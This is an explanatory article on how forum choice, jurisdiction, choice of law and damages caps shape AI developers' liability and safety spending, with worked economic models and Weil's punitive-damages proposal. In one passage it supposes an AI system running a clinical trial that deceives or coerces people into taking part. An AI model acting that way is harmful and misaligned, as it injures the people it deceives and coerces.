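# How the choice of court and limits on damages affect what AI developers spend on safety

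## How a claim for harm across borders turns into a cost for the developer

Liability for cross-border AI harm is the legal responsibility of a company that builds or sells an artificial intelligence (AI) system for injuries the system causes in another country or state. People in nearly every country use systems from a handful of companies, several of which are based in California. Someone injured by such a system may be able to sue at home, in California or elsewhere, and courts in these places may award very different sums. The sums matter for safety as well as compensation, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a financial reason to prevent them.

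In an early example, a regional mayor in Australia considered suing the US company OpenAI for defamation after its chatbot, ChatGPT, falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. He did not go ahead, but Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, points out that even this small dispute, with one victim, left open which court had power over OpenAI and whose law applied. In Tran's other example, a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a US company's model, and the chatbot gives out wrong health information. The local firm's liability is fairly clear, but the US company's is not.

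### Torts and damages

A tort is an act or omission that harms a person or property and for which the law lets the injured person sue. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the purposes of tort law are to compensate, deter and punish. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges made much of it case by case, so there are some fifty related versions.

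A defendant is liable in negligence only if it took less care than the law requires. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the claimant suffered an injury of a kind the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the connection between them is direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could have anticipated an injury of that sort.

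Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant was careless. The best-known example is product liability, under which a manufacturer or seller is liable for injury that a defective product causes to a buyer or anyone else. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. One argument for not requiring proof of carelessness is that a business can bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than a consumer can. The label "strict" is a little misleading in practice. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes product liability as a mix of standards, some close to negligence, that varies considerably from state to state.

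Courts have not settled whether product liability covers AI. Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law, since no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court treated a chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific features of its design, but OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service", according to the National Law Review. A claimant can still win in negligence when product liability does not apply. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, although the court would not extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform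 is the product*.

A claimant who wins receives damages. Economic damages compensate for financial losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings. Non-economic damages compensate for losses without a market price, such as pain or the loss of a child's companionship. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish and deter particularly egregious conduct.

A damages cap is a legal limit on what a court may award to one claimant, for one type of loss or for one event. The effect on an award depends on the type of cap. Suppose an injury costs $4 million in care and lost earnings, and a jury values the pain and suffering at $6 million. A $500,000 cap on non-economic damages, which include pain and suffering, would reduce the award from $10 million to $4.5 million. A $2 million cap on the whole award would reduce it to $2 million. *Products Liability* (2014), a Congressional Research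 Service report, says that legal changes beginning in the 1960s made damages easier to recover in the United States, and that states have passed laws limiting recovery since the 1980s.

### One claim from injury to payment

In an invented case with the same $10 million of harm, a California company sells an AI system that advises doctors on drug doses. A clinic in another country uses it, the system recommends ten times the correct dose, and a patient suffers permanent brain damage.

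The patient first needs a forum, which is the court that will hear the case, or the country or state that court belongs to. Courts in her own country would be courts of the place of harm, while those in California would be home courts, meaning courts of the place where the defendant is incorporated or headquartered. Forum shopping is choosing whichever available court is expected to give the best result. The term is usually used to criticize claimants, but defendants do the same when they ask a court to send a case elsewhere.

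Any court she picks must have personal jurisdiction, which is power over a particular defendant. The U.S. Department of State's *Enforcement of Judgments* explains that a court without it cannot enter a valid judgment imposing a personal obligation on that defendant. The company cannot easily dispute a California court's jurisdiction, but in the patient's country it may argue that it has no presence there and that the case belongs elsewhere. *If Not Here, Where?* (Bookman 2024) describes US technology companies making such arguments in Canada, Kenya and Europe. In one Kenyan case, which Bookman also described for the Transnational Litigation Blog, a content moderator in Nairobi sued Facebook's parent company Meta over the traumatic material he had to watch. Meta replied that it was neither domiciled nor doing business in Kenya. The court rejected the argument, and Meta appealed.

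A court with jurisdiction may still refuse a case under the doctrine of forum non conveniens if a court elsewhere is clearly more suitable. An American judge can do this even when the defendant is a local company and the foreign remedy is significantly less generous, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Forum Non Conveniens*. Parties to a contract can also use a forum-selection clause to agree in advance where they will bring any dispute. The clinic may have accepted such a clause when it bought the system, but the patient did not sign any contract.

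The court then uses choice-of-law rules to decide which country's or state's law governs the claim. In the United States these rules are mostly state law, and courts apply the same ones to domestic and international cases, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's introduction to the subject. So even if a claimant gets the case heard in California, the court might apply the law of the patient's country, where the injury happened, and that law might cap damages.

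The patient must then prove liability. Doctors, the clinic and the developer may all blame one another, and the developer holds the evidence about how it tested its system. Some victims cannot even identify a defendant. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose. Ramakrishnan adds that having to prove carelessness is expensive and creates uncertainty, which lowers the settlement a claimant can get and may deter her from suing. The patient has a bodily injury, which negligence law protects against much more than purely financial or emotional harm. A customer defrauded by a malfunctioning AI sales agent might have no negligence claim, however careless the developer had been.

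If the patient wins, the court sets the damages and applies any cap. She then has to collect the money where the company has assets. Suppose she won in her own country and the assets are in California. Most US states presume that a final foreign money judgment should be recognized, with some listed exceptions, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments*. One exception applies when the foreign court lacked personal jurisdiction by US constitutional standards. The US approach to jurisdiction over out-of-state companies is often narrower than that of other countries, according to Bookman's summary for the same blog. The patient could therefore win at home, on a basis for jurisdiction that is ordinary there, and be unable to enforce the judgment in California. For defamation claims, a federal statute also forbids US courts to enforce a foreign judgment unless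 the defendant would have been liable under American constitutional standards, so a victory in Australia might have been of little use to the mayor against assets in the United States.

An American injured by a system whose developer keeps its assets overseas also faces uncertainty in collecting on a U.S. judgment. The United States has no treaty in force with any country on the general enforcement of court judgments. The U.S. Department of State attributes this mainly to a perception abroad that American awards are excessive, though it says that foreign courts generally may enforce awards that don't include punitive or multiplied damages.

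A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full judgment against it, so the most it can lose is its assets.

### Exposure and the share of harm paid

Each of these stages lowers what the company can expect to pay. The figures below are invented and apply to a case where the patient sues in her own country and the company pays any judgment in full.

| Stage | Assumption | Expected payment so far |
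|---|---|---|
| Injury | Harm of $10 million | $10 million |
| Forum | 50% chance that the court hears the case | $5 million |
| Liability | 40% chance that the patient then wins | $2 million |
| Damages | A cap cuts the award from $10 million to $2 million | $0.4 million |

The calculation is 0.5 × 0.4 × $2 million = $0.4 million. If the chance of collecting were only 75%, the figure would fall to $0.3 million.

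Exposure is the total a firm expects to pay for harm to all its victims, after allowing for victims who never sue, cases that fail, limits on damages and judgments that are not enforced. If the system injures four patients in the same way and only one of them sues, the harm is $40 million but the exposure is still $0.4 million. The share of harm paid is the firm's exposure in one country divided by the harm it causes there. In this example the share is 1%, and it would be 4% if all four patients sued.

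Punitive damages raise the share of the harm that the company expects to pay, in principle to more than 100%, but the award would have to be large. If the claimant has a 20% chance of winning anything (0.5 × 0.4), the award would have to reach $50 million, five times the harm, for the company to expect to pay the full $10 million.

The vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe. Expected damages still influence the settlement, because a company has little reason to pay much more than it expects to lose at trial, plus the legal fees and trouble it avoids. They also affect whether the company prevents the injury. A $1 million safeguard certain to prevent one $10 million injury would be well worth having, but it would save the company only $0.4 million in expected damages.

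### Does exposure follow the harm or the firm?

A developer's exposure could depend on where the harm happens or on where the developer is based. In the first case, Kenyan courts and law determine what it pays for an injury in Kenya, and Canadian courts and law determine what it pays for one in Canada. In the second, injured people from any country can sue where the developer is based, under the law of that place, and collect from its assets there.

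Canadian plaintiffs have sued US technology companies both in Canada and in the United States. Frank Giustra, a Canadian businessman, sued Twitter in British Columbia over posts he considered defamatory. Twitter argued that California was the better place for the case. A suit there would have been hopeless, since a US statute, Section 230, shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, and the Canadian courts kept the case. It settled in January 2023. Bookman sees cases like this one as part of a wider shift in which US technology companies are losing the advantage of their home courts. But a Canadian mother has since sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide in state court in California, where the company is based, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*.

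The two answers hardly differ for a local business, whose customers and headquarters are in the same place, but they can differ greatly for a company in one US state with users in nearly every country. Suppose a California developer causes $100 million of harm a year, $10 million of it in California and $90 million elsewhere, and pays for 20% of the harm under California's courts and law but 4% on average under those of other places.

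| | Exposure if it follows the place of harm | Exposure if it follows the firm's base |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $5.6 million | $20 million |
| A California cap halves that state's share to 10% | $4.6 million | $10 million |
| Instead, everywhere else doubles its share to 8% | $9.2 million | $20 million |

If liability depends on where the developer is based, a damages cap passed in California halves what the developer expects to pay for injuries in Kenya or Canada, regardless of any damages laws those countries pass. If liability depends on where the harm occurs, the California cap has a fairly small effect, and the developer's exposure depends mostly on foreign courts.

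A court in one place may apply the law of another. Suppose the patient with the $10 million injury sues first in California, where she has a 30% chance of keeping her case in court and, if it stays there, the same 40% chance of winning. If California law governs and sets no cap, that attempt is worth $1.2 million. If the judge dismisses the case, she can still pursue her $0.4 million claim at home, which brings the total to $1.48 million. If the California court instead applies her own country's $2 million cap, the total is only $0.52 million. On these figures, her gain from suing in California depends mostly on which law limits her damages and much less on which court hears her case.

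## What economic models say about damages caps and spending on safety

Economists usually study liability by imagining a single firm that might cause an accident and can spend money to make it less likely. In Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the firm spends x on safety, and an accident causing a loss of h then happens with probability p(x). Each extra dollar lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before it. The total cost to society is x + p(x)·h, the safety spending plus the expected harm. This total is lowest when one more dollar spent on safety would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. A firm that had to pay for all the harm it caused would choose that level of spending on its own.

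Suppose the law caps the total award at K. If every victim sues and wins, the firm minimises x + p(x)·min(h, K), where min(h, K) is the smaller of the harm and the cap. It stops spending when another dollar would reduce expected damages by only a dollar, which happens when −p′(x)·min(h, K) = 1. Here p′(x) is the change in probability per extra dollar. The cap therefore reduces spending on safety only if K is less than h.

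In a simple example, an accident would cost $400 million and has a 4% chance of happening if the firm spends nothing on safety. Spending x million dollars cuts the chance to 4% divided by (1 + x). Without a cap on damages, the firm spends $3 million, which cuts the chance to 1%. With a $100 million cap, it spends $1 million, which cuts the chance to 2%. With a cap of $25 million or less, it spends nothing.

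The firm in this model cares only about what courts make it pay, but real firms can also lose customers. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) that market forces push firms to prevent product accidents but do much less to prevent harm to bystanders. Customers also cannot avoid a risk they cannot see, which is why Hylton, in *The Law and Economics of Products Liability* (2013), thinks liability is most useful for products with obvious benefits and hidden dangers. A cap should therefore matter most for hidden dangers and for harm to people who never chose the product, such as the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack. Litigation can also deter a company by damaging its reputation, and Ramakrishnan cites studies in which this deterred companies more than the money did. A capped claim can still cause that damage if someone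 finds it worth bringing.

### The same cap under strict liability and negligence

A developer often has to either buy a safety measure or do without it. Suppose a $1.5 million measure would cut the chance of a $100 million harm from 4% to 2%. It would prevent $2 million of expected harm, so it is worth having.

Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay 4% of K without the measure and 2% of K with it. Buying the measure saves 2% of K, which is more than $1.5 million only if K exceeds $75 million.

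Suppose instead that courts apply a negligence rule, require the measure and never make mistakes. A developer that buys the measure owes nothing even if the accident happens, while one that doesn't expects to pay 4% of K. Buying the measure saves the full 4%, so the developer buys it if K exceeds $37.5 million.

| Cap on the total award | Strict liability: expected cost without / with the measure | Negligence: expected cost without / with the measure |
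|---|---|---|
| None | $4m / $3.5m (buys) | $4m / $1.5m (buys) |
| $80m | $3.2m / $3.1m (buys) | $3.2m / $1.5m (buys) |
| $50m | $2m / $2.5m (does not buy) | $2m / $1.5m (buys) |
| $30m | $1.2m / $2.1m (does not buy) | $1.2m / $1.5m (does not buy) |

A $50 million cap therefore doubles the chance of an accident under strict liability but doesn't change it under negligence. According to Shavell, this is because taking proper care removes liability entirely under negligence but only makes it less likely under strict liability. Hylton writes that without caps, the two rules lead to the same level of care "to a first approximation".

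Real courts make mistakes, which bring the thresholds under the two rules closer together. If courts hold a careless developer liable three times out of four, and a careful one once in four, the negligence threshold rises from $37.5 million to $60 million. Victims who never sue, or who lose for unrelated reasons, also raise the thresholds. If only half of valid claims succeed, the developer will not buy the measure under strict liability even without a cap, because it would save only $1 million. A cap therefore doesn't change that decision. Under negligence, the developer would buy the measure without a cap, but not with a cap of $75 million or less.

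The effect of a cap on AI developers therefore depends partly on which liability rule applies to them, and the law is unsettled. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that the rule should vary with the use of AI and the kind of harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability for catastrophes caused by the most advanced systems.

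Under a negligence rule, the careful developer still causes $2 million of expected harm and pays for none of it, so it has too little reason to ask whether it should release the system at all. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, argues that negligence cannot deal with dangers that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan disagrees, pointing out that courts have treated selling an excessively dangerous drug as negligent in itself. He doubts that a jury would excuse a developer for releasing a model whose dangerous behaviour it could not control, and he found no case in which an AI developer had tried that defence. On his reading, a court could treat the release itself as negligent, and a developer could avoid liability by not releasing the model.

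### Measures that make a harm smaller

Some safety measures limit the damage after something has gone wrong. For example, a developer might monitor its system closely enough to switch it off after the first few injuries. In *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003) extended the standard model to such measures and found that a limit on what the firm pays can completely remove its incentive to take them.

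Suppose the chance of an accident is fixed at 4%, and a $1 million monitoring system would reduce the harm from $100 million to $60 million. The system would reduce expected harm by $1.6 million. Under strict liability with the total award capped at $50 million, the developer would pay $50 million after an accident with or without monitoring, so it gains nothing by buying the system. It would buy only if the cap exceeded $85 million, because it would still owe $60 million with monitoring, and the system must cut the award by more than $25 million to save more than $1 million in expected payments. Under a negligence rule that requires monitoring, the cap would only have to exceed $25 million, because a developer that complies owes nothing.

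A 50% chance of escaping suit reduces the expected payment from $4 million to $2 million, as the $50 million cap does. But the developer still pays less, on average, for a smaller harm, so monitoring would save it $0.8 million, compared with nothing under the cap.

The same cap can increase spending on other kinds of safety. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest give the example of a shipowner who can buy navigation equipment to prevent a wreck, and lifeboats to save people if one happens. If liability is capped, the owner may skip the lifeboats. Each wreck then costs the owner more than it would have with lifeboats aboard, so the owner may buy more navigation equipment than is sensible. By the same logic, a developer might test heavily before release and spend little on detecting injuries afterwards.

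### Caps per claimant, per type of loss and per event

Each kind of cap rewards different precautions. Suppose a faulty medical system injures ten patients, each of whom suffers $4 million in care and lost earnings and $6 million in pain and suffering. The developer could halve the harm by stopping the system after five patients or by making every injury half as severe.

| Cap | Pays for ten full injuries | Pays if only five patients are injured | Pays if all ten injuries are half as severe |
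|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100m | $50m | $50m |
| $500,000 per patient for non-economic damages | $45m | $22.5m | $25m |
| $2m per patient | $20m | $10m | $20m |
| $20m per event | $20m | $20m | $20m |

The developer would pay the same amount for the full accident under the $2 million cap per patient as under the $20 million cap per event. But the cap per patient still rewards the developer for injuring fewer people, while the cap per event rewards neither improvement.

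A cap on non-economic damages keeps more of both incentives, but the developer pays for a much smaller share of the harm to some victims than to others. If a child dies, the parents may have $100,000 in financial losses and $6 million in non-economic losses. Under a $500,000 cap, they receive $600,000, about a tenth of the harm, while each injured patient in the table receives 45%. A developer with a limited safety budget would then gain more by protecting well-paid adults than by protecting children.

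When the product is software, it can also be unclear what counts as one event under a per-event cap. If one version of a chatbot gives dangerous advice in a thousand separate conversations, a court could count one event or a thousand. A $20 million cap would cover all the injuries together if the court counted one event, but would rarely limit any award if it counted a thousand.

### When the firm cannot pay

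Economists call the effect of limited assets on care the judgment-proof problem. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability as a $30,000 one. A utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest analyse legal caps and limited assets with the same formula, and the most a firm can lose is the lower of the two.

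Ramakrishnan applies this to an AI developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe would cost $1 trillion with the safer release and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. Under strict liability, the developer has no financial reason to choose the safer release, because either catastrophe would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers can make this argument to its management under negligence but not under strict liability.

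In another of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Cost plus expected harm | Cost plus expected payment under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4bn | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2.01bn | $60m |
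| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1.05bn | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two better programmes, depending on how closely the courts' standard of reasonable care reflects the reduction in risk. The standard model supports this only in part. If courts require the advanced programme, the developer complies, since $50 million is less than $60 million. If they require the comprehensive one, the developer finds it cheaper to keep the basic programme, be negligent and risk bankruptcy. It would comply only if it had more than $30 billion at stake. A very demanding standard of care could therefore produce less safety than a moderate one when a firm has little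 at stake.

Economic models differ on whether negligence always leads to more care than strict liability. Shavell assumed that spending on care does not reduce the money available for damages. If it does, a firm facing bankruptcy pays for safety partly with money it would have lost anyway. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) finds that strict liability can then lead to more care than negligence. In the example of the $1.5 million measure, this effect lowers the strict-liability threshold only slightly, from $75 million in assets to $73.5 million. The effect does not arise when a legal cap limits a solvent firm's damages, because spending on safety does not lower the cap.

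Insurance could make more money available, but firms with few assets have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would cover losses the victim would otherwise have borne. Governments can make insurance compulsory, and Shavell (2005) concludes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this tends to improve care if insurers can observe it and weaken it if they cannot. His earlier paper gives the example of a utility with $200 million of its own and a compulsory $1 billion policy. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its staff, the utility may train them less than it would have with its own $200 million at risk. Requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets avoids this problem but can exclude firms that could have paid for the harm they were likely to cause. Neither remedy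 can raise a firm's liability above a legal cap, so requiring $1 billion of insurance adds nothing to deterrence if the law limits awards to $200 million.

### Punitive damages and the cost of litigation

Economists justify punitive damages mainly as a correction for harms that injurers would otherwise not pay for. If an injurer causes harm D and has to pay with probability q, its expected payment under compensation alone is only qD. Punitive damages P raise the expected payment to q(D + P), which equals the harm when P = D(1 − q)/q. If q is 5%, punitive damages should be nineteen times the compensation. A law that capped punitive damages at three times compensation would allow a full correction only where at least one valid claim in four succeeded.

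This theory offers little support for a cap. Miceli and Stone (2010), in *The Determinants of State-Level Caps on Punitive Damages*, quote the economists Polinsky and Shavell, who concluded that caps are inappropriate unless juries are systematically biased. But actual awards do not follow the formula closely. Courts look at whether the defendant acted maliciously and seldom consider how many similar injuries went unpunished. Miceli and Stone describe a survey of state court cases from 1991 and 1992 in which 6% of winning plaintiffs received punitive damages, with no predictable pattern. Polinsky thought the results were consistent with random awards. The size of the awards was less arbitrary, since it rose with the compensation. Random awards are not necessarily too high on average, but they are a poor guide to which precautions a developer should take.

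Punitive damages can also reduce spending on safety if a firm is close to the limit of what it can pay. Suppose the developer deciding on the $1 million monitoring system has $90 million in assets. Under strict liability it buys the system, because its assets are above the $85 million threshold. If courts add punitive damages equal to half the harm, even the smaller $60 million accident costs the developer $90 million. It would then lose everything with or without monitoring, so it doesn't buy the system. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that this can happen whenever a firm controls the size of the harm and might be unable to pay.

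Miceli and Stone's case for a cap rests on the cost of litigation. Suppose a victim has lost $1 million and would have to spend $200,000 to sue. Suing is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is at least 20%. If courts add $1 million in punitive damages, that threshold falls to 10%. The threat of these extra suits makes the firm more careful, but the suits also cost both sides money. In Miceli and Stone's model, the best level of punitive damages balances the two effects and leaves firms somewhat less careful than they would be if suing were free.

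Caps are therefore easier to justify where lawsuits are expensive and harder to justify where injuries are large. With a $10 million loss and the same legal costs, victims would sue even without punitive damages if they had a 2% chance of winning, so punitive damages bring in few additional cases. Miceli and Stone acknowledge that the mathematics does not strictly settle either prediction and that they rely on the effects they expect to dominate. They found some support in when US states adopted caps between 1981 and 2007. States that spent more on courts and legal services were more likely to adopt one, and states with larger economies, which they used as a proxy for larger damages, were less likely. Political ideology also mattered. This evidence helps explain why legislatures pass caps but does not show how firms respond to them. The argument also concerns only punitive damages, and gives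 little support to a cap on compensation for a catastrophe.

### Weil's proposal for uninsurable risks

Some harms are too large for any damages award to cover. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil calls them "practically non-compensable". They include human extinction, disasters that leave no working courts, and accidents that kill so many people that neither the company nor any insurer could pay.

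In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the view of van der Merwe and colleagues that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. He proposes charging developers for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller, related accident happens. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The developer would pay for their injuries and, through punitive damages, for the risk that a system that would do this might have caused a catastrophe.

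Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the formula as S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA). S is the punitive award to one plaintiff. N is the expected uninsurable harm from releasing the system, or the probability of that harm multiplied by its size. CP/CT is the plaintiff's share of all the ordinary harm the system was expected to cause. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the uninsurable risk, and EA is the average of that measure across all ordinary injuries.

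Weil supposes that a system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If a court valued extinction at $10 million for each of 8 billion people, N, the total shared among the victims, would be $80 billion. A patient who suffered $2 million of the $40 million in ordinary harm would receive 5% of that, or $4 billion, if the injury had an average connection to the extinction risk. If the connection were only a fifth as strong, the award would be $800 million. The developer could not avoid these payments by preventing only some of the small accidents, because the remaining victims would share the same N. It would have to make a catastrophe less likely or prevent all the small accidents.

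The total would also depend heavily on the jury's estimate of the risk. If one side's experts put the chance of extinction at one in 10 million and the other's put it at one in 100,000, the total could be anything from $8 billion to $800 billion. Weil suggests using safety tests to estimate how likely a model is to be capable of causing a particular catastrophe, and how likely it would be to do so if it were. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts' estimates to be improvised and to vary widely, and thinks companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. The judgment-proof problem also applies, because a developer with $20 billion would treat an $80 billion punitive award as a $20 billion one.

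Existing law is a further obstacle. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil accepts that punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and that no court has based them on harm that did not happen. He also concedes, in a post for the research institute LawAI, that the scheme would not work well for dangers that don't cause smaller accidents first, since extinction without a near miss would lead to no lawsuits.

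Trout proposes that the government charge each developer a compulsory fee before it trains a large model, based on risk estimates from a regular survey of experts. This avoids waiting for an accident and does not depend on the developer surviving one, but Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing.

### Testing for risks and withholding useful products

The standard model assumes that a firm knows how likely an accident is. Developers of advanced AI often have to test their systems to find out, and Ramakrishnan argues that liability can discourage them from testing. Tests can help a company show that it took reasonable care, but they can also give plaintiffs evidence that the product causes harm and that the company knew about it, which may lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic substances have faced the same incentive. Regulators in many other industries can demand tests,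 but Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regulatory regime for AI.

Weil's proposal could further discourage testing, because an internal test showing a small chance of catastrophe might become the basis for a multibillion-dollar award. But Weil would have juries count risks that the developer reasonably should have known about, so ignorance would not always protect it. A cap on punitive damages would reduce the penalty for knowing about a risk, so it might encourage some testing. Ramakrishnan opposes abolishing punitive and pain-and-suffering awards to encourage testing, since compensation alone can leave companies with much too little reason to be careful. He also thinks strict liability would not solve the problem, because evidence of bad conduct would still increase awards, and evidence that a product causes harm would be even more costly to the company that collected it.

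Developers can also make harm harder to trace by publishing a model for anyone to download. A developer may have a record of a criminal using a model through its own service, but when the model is downloadable, victims of a cyberattack may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Liability can therefore encourage developers to choose this riskier form of release, although a court applying a negligence rule might treat that choice as careless.

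Liability may also keep useful products off the market. Suppose a model that helps programmers find security flaws would earn its developer $60 million, bring other people $200 million in benefits, and cause $100 million in expected harm even with all reasonable precautions. Under full strict liability, the developer would lose $40 million by releasing it and so would not, even though release would make society $160 million better off. Capping the developer's liability at $50 million would make release profitable, but would also weaken its incentive to take further precautions. Under a negligence rule, the developer could profitably release the model without a cap, because a careful developer owes nothing. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly for this reason, though he warns that legal costs and mistaken verdicts could still deter useful releases, and suggests that judges may need to dismiss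 many weak claims early.

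## What the models predict when one AI system is used in many countries

A developer with users in many countries pays a different share of the harm in each, and it can take two kinds of safety measure. A company-wide measure, such as retraining a medical chatbot to stop recommending dangerous doses, is part of the model or service itself, so it works wherever people use it. A local measure, such as a filter that checks doses against the drug names used in one country, applies only to users in that country.

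Suppose a company-wide measure costs M and prevents harm Hᵢ in country i, where the developer pays a share sᵢ of the harm. The developer saves sᵢHᵢ in that country, so it buys the measure if

M < s₁H₁ + s₂H₂ + … + sₙHₙ.

The measure is worth having for all the countries together if M is less than H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ. The developer compares the cost of a local measure in country i with sᵢHᵢ alone.

### Three countries and one safety measure

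In an invented example, a developer based in country A causes $20 million of harm a year in each of countries A, B and C. A company-wide safety measure costing $16 million a year would halve the harm, preventing $10 million in each country. The total benefit of $30 million is nearly twice the measure's cost. If victims sue in their own countries, the developer pays damages equal to 80% of the harm in A, 30% in B and 5% in C.

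| | Saving in A | Saving in B | Saving in C | Total saving | Buys the $16m measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims sue at home | $8m | $3m | $0.5m | $11.5m | No |
| All victims can sue in A | $8m | $8m | $8m | $24m | Yes |
| All can sue in A, but a cap cuts A's share to 50% | $5m | $5m | $5m | $15m | No |
| Victims sue at home, and B raises its share to 80% | $8m | $8m | $0.5m | $16.5m | Yes |

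When victims sue at home, the developer does not buy the measure, so even people in A go without it, although the developer pays for most of the harm it does there. If everyone can sue in A under A's law, the developer buys the measure. Capping damages in A then leads the developer to drop it, and people in all three countries lose it. If victims sued at home, the same cap would not affect the developer's decision, because it would not buy the measure even without a cap.

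The measure costs 53% of the harm it prevents, so the developer buys it when the average share across the three countries exceeds 53%. If B raises its share to 80%, the average rises from 38% to 55% and the developer buys the measure. People in C then gain $10 million of protection, though their own courts account for only $0.5 million of the developer's saving. If the harm prevented differs between countries, those where the measure prevents more harm count for more in the average.

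Local measures depend much more on each country's own law. Suppose a filter against some other danger costs $4 million per country and would prevent $10 million of harm in each. If victims sue at home, the filter saves the developer $8 million in damages in A, $3 million in B and $0.5 million in C, so the developer buys it only for A. B could get the filter by raising the share of harm that developers must pay for above 40%, but a change in A's law would not help B.

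C's free protection also depends on the developer having no cheap way to treat countries differently. If country-specific filters could replace the company-wide measure, then after B's change the developer would buy one for A and one for B, and people in C would get no protection from either. The two filters would cost $8 million and save $16 million, a net gain of $8 million. The company-wide measure would cost $16 million and save $16.5 million, a net gain of $0.5 million.

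These figures assume strict liability and a developer that pays the same share of every dollar of harm, which it would not do under a per-event cap. The saving can be larger under a negligence rule. If A's courts required the measure and a careful developer owed nothing there, buying it would save the developer 80% of the whole $20 million in A, or $16 million. That equals the cost of the measure, so the small savings in B and C would make it worth buying. But a court that compared the $16 million cost with only the $10 million of harm prevented in A would not require the measure, so it would have to count the benefit to foreigners as well.

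### Whether prices can reflect each country's law

So far, the shares have been assumed to be fixed, but legislators and judges can change them, and companies can change their prices or move. Scholars have studied these reactions mainly for goods sold across American state lines.

Klerman (2012), in *Personal Jurisdiction and Product Liability*, argues that injured consumers should be able to sue in the state where they bought the product. If consumers had to sue where the manufacturer or its distributor was based, he expects manufacturers would choose lenient states and states would weaken their laws to attract them. Consumers would not respond by shopping elsewhere, because they rarely know whose law would apply or what it provides. He doubts that many tort professors could say whether Ohio's product liability law is more favourable than Colorado's.

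A manufacturer can avoid being sued where customers buy its product only if it stops selling there, but it can charge more in states where lawsuits cost it more. Residents then pay for their own compensation through higher prices, so their legislators have a reason to weigh that compensation against the higher prices.

Klerman's conclusion depends on consumers knowing little about the law. If buyers understood it, he thinks the best rule would give manufacturers the most control over where they were sued, because those who picked bad courts would lose sales. He would enforce forum-selection clauses against large business customers, such as airlines, that can study the law and bargain over the price. A hospital group buying a diagnostic system might be in a similar position, but its patients and people who sign up for a chatbot are not.

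The argument also depends on prices varying from state to state. Klerman expects the differences to be small, citing studies in which limits on liability lowered health insurance premiums by 2.1% and the price of small aircraft by about 1%. He accepts that manufacturers of low-risk products may not bother to set separate prices. If prices do not vary, suing where the product was bought has no advantage over suing where the injury happened or where the victim lives, and courts in those last two places might be slightly cheaper to use.

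People can also undermine separate prices by shopping across a border. *Federalism and Tort Reform*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes a newspaper column in which law professor Michael Krauss gives the example of West Virginians who buy a product in Maryland, where it is cheaper, and are still protected by West Virginia's law if it injures them at home. Krauss proposed applying the law of the state where a shop first sold the product.

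Whether an AI developer can pass the cost of a country's damages awards on to users there depends on how it charges. If a chatbot is free, the developer has no price to raise in a country with generous courts. If a subscription costs the same everywhere, users in other countries help pay for those courts' awards. But a developer that bills customers directly could set prices by country more easily than a manufacturer that sells through wholesalers, because it may already know where its customers live. Klerman suggests that such a manufacturer could charge distributors a second instalment for each item sold in a high-liability state, but someone would have to track the goods.

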